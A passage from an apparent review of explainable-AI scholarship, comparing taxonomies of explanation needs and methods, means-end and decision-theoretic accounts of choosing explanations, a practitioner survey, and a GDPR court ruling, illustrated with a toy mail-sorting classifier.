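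In *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider (2026) studied reviews of ordinary apps, with or without AI. They define an explanation need as a gap in someone's knowledge about software that they want to understand. A user may express it as a question or only as confusion. They combined existing classifications with their own analysis of 4,495 reviews, 2,185 of which contained at least one such need.

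Their taxonomy gives every need four labels, which record whether it concerns an update or future plans, whether it involves unexpected behaviour such as a wrong result or lost data, whether it concerns a confusing or changed feature, and which part of the system or its surroundings it is about. One of their examples is "Why was the offline mode removed after the latest update?" No explanation of a machine-learning model would answer this question, because the app's developers made that decision. None of the lists drawn from the literature has an obvious heading for it.

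Earlier studies of users' needs also sorted them by subject. Obaidi and colleagues describe one by Droste and colleagues, who surveyed 84 people and sorted 315 needs into system behaviour, interaction, domain knowledge, privacy and security, and user interface. Sorting by subject shows what people don't understand, but not what they would do with an answer.

The purpose can be hard to infer from the wording. In a test of the initial taxonomy, two raters independently labelled 104 reviews. They agreed on 75% of the individual labels, but on all four labels for only 35 reviews. All 23 of their disagreements about unexpected behaviour were over whether the review described any. Similarly, if Alice writes "Why is Bob's message in my hockey folder?", she may be asking how the program works or reporting a bug. An accurate answer about Bob's name would satisfy her curiosity but not fix the program.

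Obaidi and colleagues then clarified the definitions, and three other raters applied the final version to a separate set of 5,004 reviews. For the three dimensions covering time, behaviour and features, agreement on individual categories ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much the revision improved agreement, or whether the taxonomy leads to better software.

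Schemes based on users' questions also miss problems that users haven't noticed. If Bob wrote only about hockey, his messages would all go to the right folder, and Alice would have no reason to ask about his name. Carol might still want to remove the name in case he later wrote about baseball.

### Where understanding and correcting fit

| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Understanding | Correcting |
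|---|---|---|---|
| Wick and Thompson | Audience | Reconstructive explanations for end users, though these may explain the problem better than the program | Traces for designers |
| Adadi and Berrada | Reason for explaining | No heading for understanding the model; partly covered by control | Control and improvement |
| Tintarev and Masthoff | Effect on the user | Transparency | Scrutability |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Goal, matched to audiences | Informativeness | Accessibility and interactivity, but not with developers as a main audience |
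| Langer and colleagues | Desideratum, matched to stakeholders | Not on the list, because it is a step towards everything on it | Debugability, for developers |
| Question types described by Zhang and colleagues | The user's question | Most of the questions | No heading, except perhaps "how-to" |
| Obaidi and colleagues | Subject of the user's question | Every entry is a gap in understanding | No heading for fixing, only for unexpected behaviour and bugs |

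Correction fits into all five schemes drawn from the research literature, but the schemes differ on who does it. Three name different audiences, and the other two don't distinguish users from developers. Anyone choosing a method therefore has to decide who will make the corrections before a survey's list is much help.

The schemes also tend to combine finding a fault with fixing it. Langer and colleagues include both in debugability, and Adadi and Berrada's control covers identifying flaws and debugging. A survey could credit a method with either goal for revealing that the classifier relies on Bob's name, even if the method gives Carol no way to change that.

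### Is understanding an aim or a step?

Langer and colleagues deliberately left understanding off their list. In their model, an explanation method provides information that helps a person understand the system, and that understanding affects whether the person gets what they want. They criticise researchers for treating understanding as one benefit among many when, in their view, the other benefits depend on it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues similarly write that understanding a system better can lead to correcting its deficiencies.

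Langer and colleagues distinguish two ways to satisfy a desideratum. It is satisfied epistemically if a person can tell whether the system has the property they want, and substantially if the system actually has it. For example, an explanation may let a regulator judge whether a system meets ethical standards without making the system more ethical. Similarly, an explanation can show Carol that the classifier relies on Bob's name, but the classifier will keep relying on it until she changes something.

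Their model helps show why an explanation has failed. If Carol misreads the weights, she may need a clearer explanation. If she reads them correctly but lacks permission to edit the model, a clearer explanation won't help, and she needs access.

Even when the goal is discovery, understanding the model is a step towards understanding something else. Langer and colleagues include scientific insight among their 29 desiderata, and scientists often want to understand things for their own sake. But a scientist who uses a model to study a disease wants to understand the disease, and understanding the model helps with that. Experiments may also be needed. Vilone and Longo note that the associations a model finds may not be causal, and that scientists can use unexpected ones as hypotheses to test.

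Some people want to understand a model for its own sake, because they study models or are curious. Alice may wonder why a message is in the wrong folder without intending to do anything about it. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* covers her case because it treats user understanding and practical utility as separate dimensions.

A more serious problem for Langer and colleagues is that some of the goals on their list require very little understanding. Deployers want users to accept their systems, and a fluent but false explanation might persuade them to. Correcting a system can also require little understanding, as when Alice removes the fault by deleting old messages but never learns that the program uses senders' names.

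Langer and colleagues could reply that Alice did understand which messages were to blame, and they do allow for different degrees and kinds of understanding. This reply is reasonable, but it makes their claim much weaker. If even a little understanding counts, knowing that a goal requires understanding isn't enough to choose an explanation. One still has to work out what a particular person needs to understand to do a particular thing.

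### Goals that conflict

Tintarev and Masthoff recommend choosing the main aims before designing or evaluating an explanation, because pursuing one can damage another. Their main example is persuading people and helping them make good decisions. To measure effectiveness, they use a method from earlier work by Bilgic and Mooney. A person rates a film after reading the explanation, watches the film and rates it again. The measure is the difference between the two ratings:

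Rating₁ − Rating₂

The closer the difference between the expected and actual ratings is to zero, the better the explanation prepared the person for the film. Suppose an explanation leads someone to expect to rate a film 5, but they rate it 2 after watching it. The explanation was persuasive but misleading, with a difference of 3. Explanations can also please people without informing them. In Tintarev and Masthoff's experiments with films and cameras, tailoring explanations to people's interests made the explanations less effective, though it may have made people more satisfied.

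Whether transparency conflicts with trust depends on the definition of trust. Tintarev and Masthoff want explanations to increase users' confidence, while Langer and colleagues want users to have an appropriate level of trust. If Alice learns that her program sorts mail by sender, she should probably trust it less. An explanation that lowered her trust would fail by Tintarev and Masthoff's definition but succeed by Langer and colleagues'.

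Some explanations help the recipient but harm others. Langer and colleagues give the example of job applicants who ask why they scored badly on a selection test. A full answer could help later applicants game the test and make it useless to the employer. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues warn that explaining a model's inner relations to outsiders can compromise the privacy of the people in its training data.

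Balog and Radlinski tested how Tintarev and Masthoff's seven aims relate to one another. Crowd workers wrote 7,340 explanations for film recommendations, each meant to serve one aim. Other workers selected the best, and 107 people rated the explanations on all seven aims. Ratings for persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency tended to rise and fall together. Transparency and scrutability were less closely related to these five and to each other, which supports treating understanding and correcting as separate aims.

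The close relationship between persuasiveness and effectiveness doesn't show that persuasive explanations lead to good decisions. Participants rated each explanation when they read it, and did not watch the film and rate it again, so they were judging whether the explanation seemed to help them decide. Tintarev and Masthoff had warned that effectiveness measured before someone tries an item may overlap with persuasiveness.

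The scrutability ratings have a similar weakness. Participants judged whether an explanation would let them give feedback on how well the recommender had understood their preferences, but they never gave that feedback to a system that could act on it. For comparison, Balog and Radlinski included film descriptions from a search engine, which contained no assumptions about the reader's taste. When participants saw one film at a time, these descriptions scored 2.98 out of 4 for scrutability, while explanations written to reveal the recommender's assumptions so that readers could correct them scored 2.77. People may therefore feel able to correct a system even when its explanation doesn't show them any assumptions to correct.

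## Classifying the methods: what the taxonomies record and what they leave out

Carol wants to correct the mail program and needs a method that lets her do it. She could look for one in a taxonomy, a scheme that sorts explanation methods by their properties. Most taxonomies would show her whether a method works on text or needs access to the inside of a neural network, but much less about what people can do with the explanation.

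### Vilone and Longo's five criteria

Vilone and Longo found more than 200 articles that proposed new methods. The main criteria for telling these methods apart were stage (ante-hoc or post-hoc) and scope (local or global). They added three more:

- Problem type: whether the model predicts a category (classification) or a number (regression).
- Input data: numbers and categories, images, text, or time series.
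- Output format: whether the explanation consists of numbers, rules, text, pictures, or a mixture.

Surveys also divide post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific ones, but rarely apply this division to ante-hoc methods, since almost all of those are specific to one type of model.

Four well-known methods fall in different parts of this scheme. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. It calculates a feature's share by comparing the model's output with and without that feature, alongside many combinations of the others. In the toy mail classifier, each share is the feature's weight times its value minus its average. If Bob wrote half of all messages, his name contributes 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 to the score of his message about the pitcher. Missing words also get a share. If 40% of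 messages mention a goalie, the absence of that word contributes 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8.

Anchors searches for rules that guarantee a prediction, or nearly guarantee it. It tests conditions and keeps the rules with the highest estimated precision, which is the proportion of matching cases that get the same prediction. In the toy classifier, the rule "the message is from Bob" has a precision of 100%. If all combinations of words are equally likely, "the message mentions a goalie" has a precision of 87.5%, because one of the eight combinations that include the word gets a different prediction.

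Concept activation vectors test whether a neural network relies on a concept that a person has chosen, such as stripes when it recognises zebras. The person collects images with and without stripes and records how the neurons in one layer respond to them. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of responses, which gives a direction that represents stripes in that layer. The method measures how quickly the score for "zebra" rises as the responses move in that direction.

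A generalized additive model is a type of model that people can read directly. It learns a separate function for each feature and adds up the results:

y′ = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here each f can be a curve, which a person can view as a chart, whereas an ordinary weight only lets the score rise or fall in a straight line as the feature increases. If the mail program used the time of day, the curve for hockey might rise in the evening after matches and fall overnight.

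The additive model is ante-hoc, and the other three methods are post-hoc. Vilone and Longo's tables give the following codes:

| Method | Stage | Scope | Problem type | Input data | Output format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Post-hoc, model-agnostic | Global | Classification | Images | Numbers |
| Anchors | Post-hoc, model-agnostic | Global and local | Classification | Text | Rules |
| Concept activation vectors | Post-hoc, specific to neural networks | Global | Classification | Images | Numbers |
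| Generalized additive models | Ante-hoc | Global | Classification and regression | Numbers and categories | Mixed |

Some of these entries are narrower than the methods themselves. Vilone and Longo list Anchors only under text, but elsewhere in the review they quote one of its rules, which predicts a person's salary from their country and age. They list SHAP as a global method for images, whereas Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treat it as local and note that it can be applied to any input once someone has defined what counts as a feature. "Global" is defensible, since many local SHAP explanations can be combined into an overall picture, but a reader who searched the tables for methods that work on text would miss SHAP.

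SHAP and concept activation vectors also have the same five codes, and only the division into model-agnostic and model-specific methods separates them. Yet SHAP scores the features that the model receives, while a concept activation vector can represent an idea that isn't one of those features. If a neural network sorted the mail, Carol could use SHAP to score the word "bob" and a concept activation vector to test whether the network responds to a chatty writing style.

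### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, choosing ones he considered representative rather than attempting a systematic review. He found four approaches to classifying methods. They would lead to quite different descriptions of LIME, the method that deletes words at random and fits a small linear model to the results.

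Taxonomies based on functioning sort methods by how they get their information. LIME would count as a perturbation method, because it makes small changes to the input. Other methods use the model's internal structure, combine explanations from several methods, modify the model's architecture, or extract examples. Speith recommends these taxonomies to people who want to develop new methods.

Taxonomies based on results have three categories: feature importance, surrogate models and examples. LIME fits two of them, since it produces a surrogate that shows how important each feature is. Speith thinks these taxonomies suit people choosing a method for an application, because they usually know what kind of explanation their users need.

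Conceptual taxonomies describe each method along several dimensions, most of them independent. In Vilone and Longo's taxonomy, for example, LIME is post-hoc, model-agnostic and local on the main dimensions. Authors can easily add dimensions for a particular purpose, so Speith recommends conceptual taxonomies for a solid overview of the field and for work that involves several disciplines. But one paper in his review has more than 30 dimensions, which he thinks is too many for an overview.

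Mixed taxonomies, such as the one in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey, first classify methods by stage and access to the model, then divide post-hoc methods into simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith considers mixed taxonomies best for newcomers, partly because the papers that present them describe so many methods. This is odd advice, because he also warns that the four categories look mutually exclusive even though LIME could belong to all of them. Some mixed taxonomies also have no category for model-specific methods that are local or visual, although such methods exist.

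On Speith's advice, Carol should probably use a taxonomy based on results, since she is choosing a method for an application. He adds that surrogate models suit people with a solid background in machine learning, who know how to probe them. Carol may well have that background, but following this advice could leave her with a surrogate tree, which wouldn't let her correct the network.

### When taxonomies disagree

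Speith found that authors often put the same method in different categories, though sometimes only the names differ. Several authors call the use of surrogates "explanation by simplification", which he finds misleading because readers may think the method simplifies the original model.

Other disagreements are about how a method works. Two of the papers divide methods into those that alter the input and those that use the model's gradients or structure, but they classify two methods in opposite ways. One of these, integrated gradients, gradually changes a neutral input, such as a black image, into the real one. At each step, it uses gradients to measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, and it adds up the results. Either label has some basis because the method uses both altered inputs and gradients.

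Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is harder to classify. It passes a network's output score back through the layers, giving each neuron a share based on how much it contributed. The shares in each layer add up to the output score. For example, a small network that classifies mail might give a score of 6, with one hidden neuron contributing 4 and another contributing 2. If the first neuron's contribution came three quarters from "bob" and one quarter from "goalie", those words receive 3 and 1. If the second neuron's contribution came equally from "bob" and "puck", each word receives 1, so "bob" accounts for 4 of the 6 points in total.

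This calculation requires access to the inside of the network. But Vilone and Longo list LRP as model-agnostic, even though they define model-agnostic methods as ones that don't consider internal components such as weights. They also list two variants of LRP among the methods for neural networks, and Schwalbe and Finzel call LRP model-specific. Vilone and Longo's label has some support, because LRP only assumes that a classifier can be broken down into layers of computation, and they cite researchers who applied it to support vector machines, a different type of model. But a method can work on several types of model and still need access to their internals. If Carol's company rented a mail program that returned only a score for each message, she could use LIME but not LRP.

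Classifying methods by stage also causes problems. In the text of their review, Vilone and Longo name two ante-hoc methods that produce rules for neural networks and say there are no others, but their table lists four.

To reduce the confusion, Speith proposes a combined taxonomy, a database and a decision tree. The combined taxonomy would keep the conceptual dimensions and add functioning and result. In many dimensions a method could have more than one label, so LIME could be both a surrogate method and a feature-importance method. The database would let people search for methods by these labels, but the results would depend on accurate entries. If someone mistakenly entered LRP as model-agnostic, it would appear in searches for model-agnostic methods.

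The decision tree would lead people to a method through a series of questions, such as whether the system already exists or still has to be designed. Speith suggests separate trees for different areas, since some methods may be unsuitable where lives are at stake. His proposed questions concern stage, functioning and result, and his combined taxonomy has no dimension for the aim of the explanation, though a question about the aim could easily come first in such a tree.

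### Same labels, different uses

Even if every entry in Vilone and Longo's tables were correct, Carol couldn't use them to find out which methods would help her fix the mail program, because none of the five criteria covers a method's aim. Two methods can have the same labels on all five and still differ in whether anyone can use them to correct a model.

For example, Vilone and Longo code both individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots and a tool called Manifold as post-hoc, model-agnostic, global and visual, for classification and regression, with numbers or categories as input. An ICE plot has one line for each case, which shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay the same. For the toy classifier, an ICE plot of Bob's name would have a line for each message, and every line would rise by 3 points when the name was added. Alice could see how much his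 name matters, but she couldn't change anything through the plot.

Manifold is a set of interactive charts for comparing models. People can use it to select groups of cases, find the ones a model gets wrong, look for possible reasons, and repeatedly refine the model's performance. Vilone and Longo mention this refinement when describing Manifold and nothing similar when describing ICE plots, but the difference doesn't appear in the codes.

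This doesn't prove that Manifold provides correctability, since refining a model's performance doesn't necessarily remove a particular fault. Carol could also use an ICE plot to help her correct the program if she had access to the weights. She can't learn about either possibility from the codes.

Of the five criteria, stage comes closest to recording whether people can correct a model. Vilone and Longo define post-hoc methods as ones that leave the trained model unchanged, so correcting the model requires some other method. With a generalized additive model, which is ante-hoc, Carol could flatten the curve for Bob's name and the model would stop using it. But correcting an ante-hoc model isn't always that simple. Some additive models also include functions of two features, and if one of these combined Bob's name with "pitcher", Carol would have to flatten that function too.

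Vilone and Longo do not include a column for correction, though their survey had material for one. Their table of notions includes correctability, and they describe N²VIS, a tool that lets people adjust a neural network's training settings as it learns and see the effect immediately. Kulesza and colleagues designed a mail program for users to correct, but the survey lists it only among the studies that tested explanations on people, not in the tables of methods.

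### Inspecting and correcting in Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy

Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 50 surveys and merged their terms into one taxonomy, which follows the steps of building an explanation system. Its three main branches cover the problem, the properties of the component that produces the explanations, and the metrics for evaluating the result. The taxonomy does allow for correction, since it lists interactivity among those properties, alongside input, output and mathematical constraints.

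Schwalbe and Finzel define interactivity as the ability either to explore a model's workings and the reasons for its decisions step by step, or to adapt the system, which they call correctability. Alice would be exploring if she clicked on a prediction to see the words behind it, and then on a word to see its weight. Carol would be adapting the system if she changed that weight.

The distinction is useful, but a method needs only one of the two abilities to count as interactive, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether the method lets people correct anything. Anyone using the taxonomy to choose a method for correction would have to record the two abilities separately.

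Their definition of correctability is also looser than Kulesza's. It requires that a person can adapt an AI system "in a targeted manner" so that it makes correct decisions, either by relabelling data or by constraining how the model learns. It doesn't require an explanation, so relabelling Bob's message and retraining the program would arguably satisfy it, even if the program still relied on his name. The definition is reasonable as a description of a whole system, but it leaves out what the explanation has to contribute.

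Schwalbe and Finzel deliberately leave out a detailed treatment of goals. They say people should first work out what they want from an explanation, and refer readers to Langer and colleagues for a list of possible goals. Their own taxonomy covers the properties that might then matter. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but Carol would have to work out for herself which properties serve her goal.

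### Adding the audience and the question

More recent schemes pay more attention to who wants an explanation and why. Zhong (2026) describes several in *GFGE*. Cousineau and Dara (2025) try to help developers select a technique, while Mangold and colleagues (2026) organise research on designing and evaluating explanations for people. Cai and colleagues (2026) examine whether interpreting a model helps people intervene in it and improve it. Their subject is closest to correctability, but they cover only large language models.

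Zhong's own proposal, published in October 2026, is the General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE). A GFGE description of a method starts with a question, an audience and a context, including any limits on what may change. It then divides the method into operations, each with one of five roles. Three roles gather evidence from the data, the model and the output. A fourth covers additional post-hoc analysis, such as fitting a surrogate. The last, aggregation, selects and words the findings for the audience. Every claim has a record of its source, assumptions and limitations.

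The framework can distinguish explanations that look identical. Suppose Carol reads the rule "if the message is from Bob, file it under hockey". If the mail program itself uses this rule, Zhong would classify the rule as evidence from the model. If the rule comes from a surrogate tree, it is the product of post-hoc analysis. Carol can correct the program by editing the rule in the first case, but not in the second.

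Zhong compared GFGE with Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy and one other framework by applying all three to the same three methods. The comparison shows that GFGE can expose gaps in a description, such as a missing audience. But it is weak evidence that GFGE would work well for other people, because Zhong chose the methods, coded them alone, and did not run a user study.

GFGE also offers Carol less than its attention to audience suggests. The audience affects only aggregation, so if Alice and Carol asked the same question in the same context, they would get explanations based on the same evidence. Carol could ask a different question, since Zhong's list of question types is open-ended. But none of the five roles involves changing the model or checking that a fault has been fixed. People's feedback on an explanation updates the question or the context, and the analysis runs again. If Carol replied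 that the program should stop using Bob's name, she might get a clearer account of how his name affects the sorting, but the program would still sort his message about the pitcher into hockey.

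## Matching a method to an aim

Carol could read every taxonomy and still not know which method to use, because the choice depends on what she wants the explanation for. The full list of weights is useful to her but of little use to Alice, although it is equally accurate for both. Whether a method is adequate therefore depends on who will use the explanation and for what purpose.

### Topic, stakeholder, goal and instrument

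Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, builds on a rule from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Given an end that concerns what somebody believes or understands, a rational person ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further that end. Explaining a model to someone is an end of this kind, and explanation methods are the means. Four questions describe any use of a method:

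- Topic: what does the explanation cover?
- Stakeholder: who receives it?
- Goal: why do they want it?
- Instrument: which method produces it?

The topic and the stakeholder together make up the epistemic end. Reaching that end serves the goal, which may be practical, such as getting a loan. To choose an instrument, one works backwards from the goal to what the stakeholder needs to know, and then to a method that can provide that knowledge.

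The descriptive part of the account sorts existing methods using these questions. Two of Buchholz's example methods produce ordinary sentences for people who operate or rely on a system. One labels a photograph as a western grebe and mentions the bird's long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eye. The other reports that a self-driving car is moving forward because its lane is clear. A taxonomy based on output format would put both under text, but they have different topics. The bird sentence connects the image to the label by naming visible features that distinguish grebes from similar birds, while the car sentence draws on the parts of the scene the network was attending to. An engineer who wants to know what is happening inside a network would need the second kind.

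The normative part sets out which instruments people ought to use. Buchholz gives an example in which the method, topic and person stay the same and only the goal differs. A loan applicant learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. This counterfactual explanation suits her if she wants to identify and contest an unfavourable decision. It doesn't suit her if she wants to know how to get the loan next time, because it describes the model and ignores how one change in her life might cause others. If she moved to another city for a job paying £45,000, the bank could still refuse her because the model also counts time at the current address.

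Buchholz also doubts that LIME can help users decide whether to trust a model, as its inventors intended. Users may lack the mathematics to understand a local approximation, Buchholz argues, so a plain sentence might serve them better. This argument is less convincing because it relies on an assumption about what users can understand. In Kulesza and colleagues' study, people who knew nothing about machine learning made good use of word weights. Only a test with the intended users could settle whether LIME's output is too hard for them.

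### Objections to the means-end account

Buchholz answers the complaint that this account is trivial by arguing that it makes the choice of method more precise, since a more specific end leaves fewer suitable methods, while admitting that nobody needs a theory to choose a hammer for a nail or a bow for a violin. The argument is correct, but the account offers no procedure for finding out whether a method furthers an end. In practice it therefore works as a checklist, which is still useful if people tend to skip the questions on it.

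A harder objection is that the theory of knowledge is unnecessary, because ordinary planning seems to be enough to work backwards from a goal to a method. Buchholz answers that whatever the goal is, somebody first has to come to know something. This answer fits understandability well but correctability less well. Suppose Carol can have the classifier's weights on paper or on a screen where she can edit them. Both versions give the same stakeholder the same information about the same topic, so they achieve the same epistemic end, but only the screen lets her repair the classifier. Buchholz could treat the editing controls as a separate means to Carol's goal. She would then have to choose the controls along with the explanation, and the account gives little guidance on how to do that.

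Like Buchholz, Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation needs and ethical demands*, treat explainability as a means to certain ends. They argue that it has no value in itself and warn that explanations are not always useful or wanted. Some people may object that a person whom a machine has judged deserves an explanation whether or not it helps her. But an explanation she couldn't follow would hardly give her what she deserves. Respect for her is then one more aim, and some methods will serve it better than others.

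### Putting a number on an explanation

The means-end account can sort methods into suitable and unsuitable ones, but it can't say how much better one suitable method is than another. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to do this. Their framework has four main ingredients:

- The state, s, is the fact that matters to the decision and that the person doesn't know.
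- The action, a, is what the person chooses to do.
- The utility, u(a, s), is a number for how good that action is in that state.
- The signal, v, is what the person sees before choosing, such as an explanation.

Someone without the signal can only pick the action that is best on average, given how likely each state is:

R(∅) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

Someone with the signal can update the probabilities each time and pick the best action for that signal. Averaging over all the signals that might appear gives

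R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) u(a, s)

The value of the explanation is R(V) − R(∅), the best expected utility with it minus the best without it.

Suppose Carol has a new mail classifier and must decide whether to deploy it now or repair it first. The probability that it is faulty is 0.3. Deploying it now is worth 10 if it is sound and −20 if it is faulty. Repairing it first is worth 4 either way, because the delay reduces the value even if the classifier is sound. Without an explanation, the expected utility of deploying it now is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, which is less than 4, so she repairs it first.

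Now suppose she has an explanation method that flags 80% of faulty classifiers and 10% of sound ones.

| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this signal | 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31 | 0.06 + 0.63 = 0.69 |
| Probability of a fault, given the signal | 0.24 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 0.77 | 0.06 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.09 |
| Expected utility of deploying | About −13.2 | About 7.39 |
| Expected utility of repairing | 4 | 4 |
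| Best action | Repair | Deploy |

Her best expected utility is now 0.31 × 4 + 0.69 × 7.39 ≈ 6.34, so the explanation adds 2.34. A perfect explanation would let her deploy every sound classifier and repair every faulty one, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. So no explanation could add more than 4.2.

The same explanation is worth nothing to someone with no choice to make. If Carol's manager has already ordered her to deploy the classifier, the expected utility is 1 whether or not she reads the explanation. She may learn something from it, but she can't act on what she learns.

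An informative explanation can be useless even to someone who has a choice. Deploying the classifier is better than repairing it only if the probability of a fault is below 0.2. Suppose another method flags 40% of faulty classifiers and 10% of sound ones. If it doesn't flag Carol's classifier, the probability of a fault falls from 0.3 to about 0.22, which is still too high to deploy it. Carol would repair the classifier whatever the method showed, so she gains nothing from using it.

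The stakes can also reverse the ranking of two methods. With the original numbers, a cautious method that flags every faulty classifier but also 40% of sound ones would give Carol an expected utility of 6.52, slightly more than the 6.34 from the first method. If deploying a faulty classifier lost her only 5 units of utility instead of 20, the cautious method would still give 6.52, but the first would give 7.24. Buchholz's questions about topic, stakeholder and goal have the same answers in both cases. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the utilities calculate an explanation's value for a range of them and look at the worst case.

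They call the quantity in this example the independent value of an explanation, because it counts only the information in the explanation itself. Their term "theoretic value" means the gain from making perfect use of everything known about a case. This gain doesn't depend on the explanation, so a researcher can calculate it before choosing a method. If it is close to zero, no explanation will help much with the decision.

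### Applying the calculation to understanding and correcting

This framework can also cover Alice, who only wants to understand her mail program, because predicting can count as an action. The state is the folder the program will choose for a new message, the action is Alice's guess, and the utility is 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. An explanation that improves her guesses then has value, even if she has no say in whether Carol deploys the program.

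Correcting a model needs more care. In Guo and colleagues' debugging example, the action is the debugged model and the utility is its accuracy on test data. That utility could reward a classifier for relying on Bob's name, so Carol would need test messages without this clue, or a utility that penalizes relying on it. The available actions must also be ones that her access to the model allows.

Guo and colleagues also consider someone who has the full input and the model's prediction, knows how both relate statistically to the truth, and reasons perfectly. They prove that an explanation calculated from that input and prediction can't improve this person's decisions, because it contains nothing new. If explanations help a doctor or a loan officer decide, they do so because real people can't extract everything the input contains.

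Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of two earlier experiments shows how much this depends on the task. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps highlighting the words that LIME scored as important raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews as examples raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and various explanations changed accuracy by anywhere from a 2-point loss to a 1-point gain. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to how well people did unaided. People were poor at spotting deception, but on the product reviews the explanations added almost nothing to their own judgement. A pilot study without explanations might have predicted this, though the researchers worked it out only after seeing the results.

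In the deception experiment, heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlights can't show anyone how a model works. Better decisions are therefore weak evidence that people have understood the model, and the two aims need separate tests.

The result about ideal readers has an exception that matters for correction. The proof assumes that the input and the prediction determine the explanation, which is true for a single known model but not when the reader doesn't know which model they have. For example, a sound classifier and a faulty one could both send Bob's message about a goalie to the hockey folder, one because of "goalie" and the other because of "bob". Even an ideal reader couldn't tell the two apart from the message and its folder alone, but could with a feature attribution.

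Guo and colleagues ran an audit of this type on two networks, one trained on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. A language model, standing in for a human auditor, had to judge from explanations whether a network had seen the toxic comments. The explanations listed patterns in the network's internal activity. Three patterns contained nearly all the information an ideal reader could use, but even five raised the simulated auditor's accuracy by only 4 percentage points. In such a case, a more informative method would help little, and the auditor needs better training or a clearer presentation.

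### How practitioners choose

Few people seem to choose explanation methods this carefully. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods and asked each about a recent project. Respondents could give several answers to most questions.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What was the goal? | Understanding patterns in data (20), increasing trust (20), debugging or improving a model (18), complying with regulations (3) |
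| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented (18), popular (16), backed by rigorous research (10), easy for end users (8) |
| How did you check that the explanations were correct? | Comparison with expert knowledge (15), sanity checks (13), a quantitative metric (12), a user study (4), no check (8) |

The results list only four reasons for choosing a method, and none is that the method suited the goal. With so few reasons listed, respondents may not have had the chance to give that one. Eight people said they hadn't known which method to choose, and 15 said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality. Of the eight who made no check, five assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations.

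That habit is particularly risky for debugging, and so is comparing explanations with expert knowledge, which is the most popular check. If an explanation correctly shows that a classifier relies on Bob's name, a hockey expert will find the explanation absurd. A developer who discards explanations that experts find absurd will therefore discard the ones that reveal faults. Comparison with experts can show whether a model reasons as they do, but only if the developer has already confirmed by other means that the explanation is faithful.

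Respondents were fairly satisfied. Fifteen said the method had helped significantly with their goals, and 11 said it had helped moderately. But the sample is small, 24 of the 34 worked in academia, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Respondents' satisfaction is also weak evidence that the methods helped, because nearly half didn't know how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

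The same researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability, and 11% reported a user study. Someone looking for a method will therefore find many candidates, often with some evidence of faithfulness, but little evidence about whether they help people in practice.

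These percentages are approximate. The researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them. The true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 30%, and 25 checks are too few to identify which of the 20 questions the model handled badly. The answers also record what papers claim, which may differ from what their researchers did. The main analysis left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In smaller samples from a vision conference and a language conference, about 19% of papers had user studies. Even so, only very large errors would overturn the finding that most papers offer new methods and few test them on people.

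Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should prioritize definitions and evaluation over developing more methods. They argue that theory could catch up later in other parts of deep learning because increasingly accurate predictions gave a clear measure of progress, whereas explanation research has no such measure. The argument works well for methods that claim to help people but is weaker for research that studies networks out of scientific interest, which they explicitly exempt.

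### An aim fixed by law

The person choosing a method can't always choose the aim. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Buchholz had complained that the GDPR doesn't specify what its transparency requirements are meant to achieve. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

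The company had told the customer that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it provided, including her score, suggested that her credit was very good, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought that the company should include a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

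The European judges held that the main purpose of the information is to let a person express her view of an automated decision and contest it. She is therefore entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Vienna court could instead find it sufficient to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

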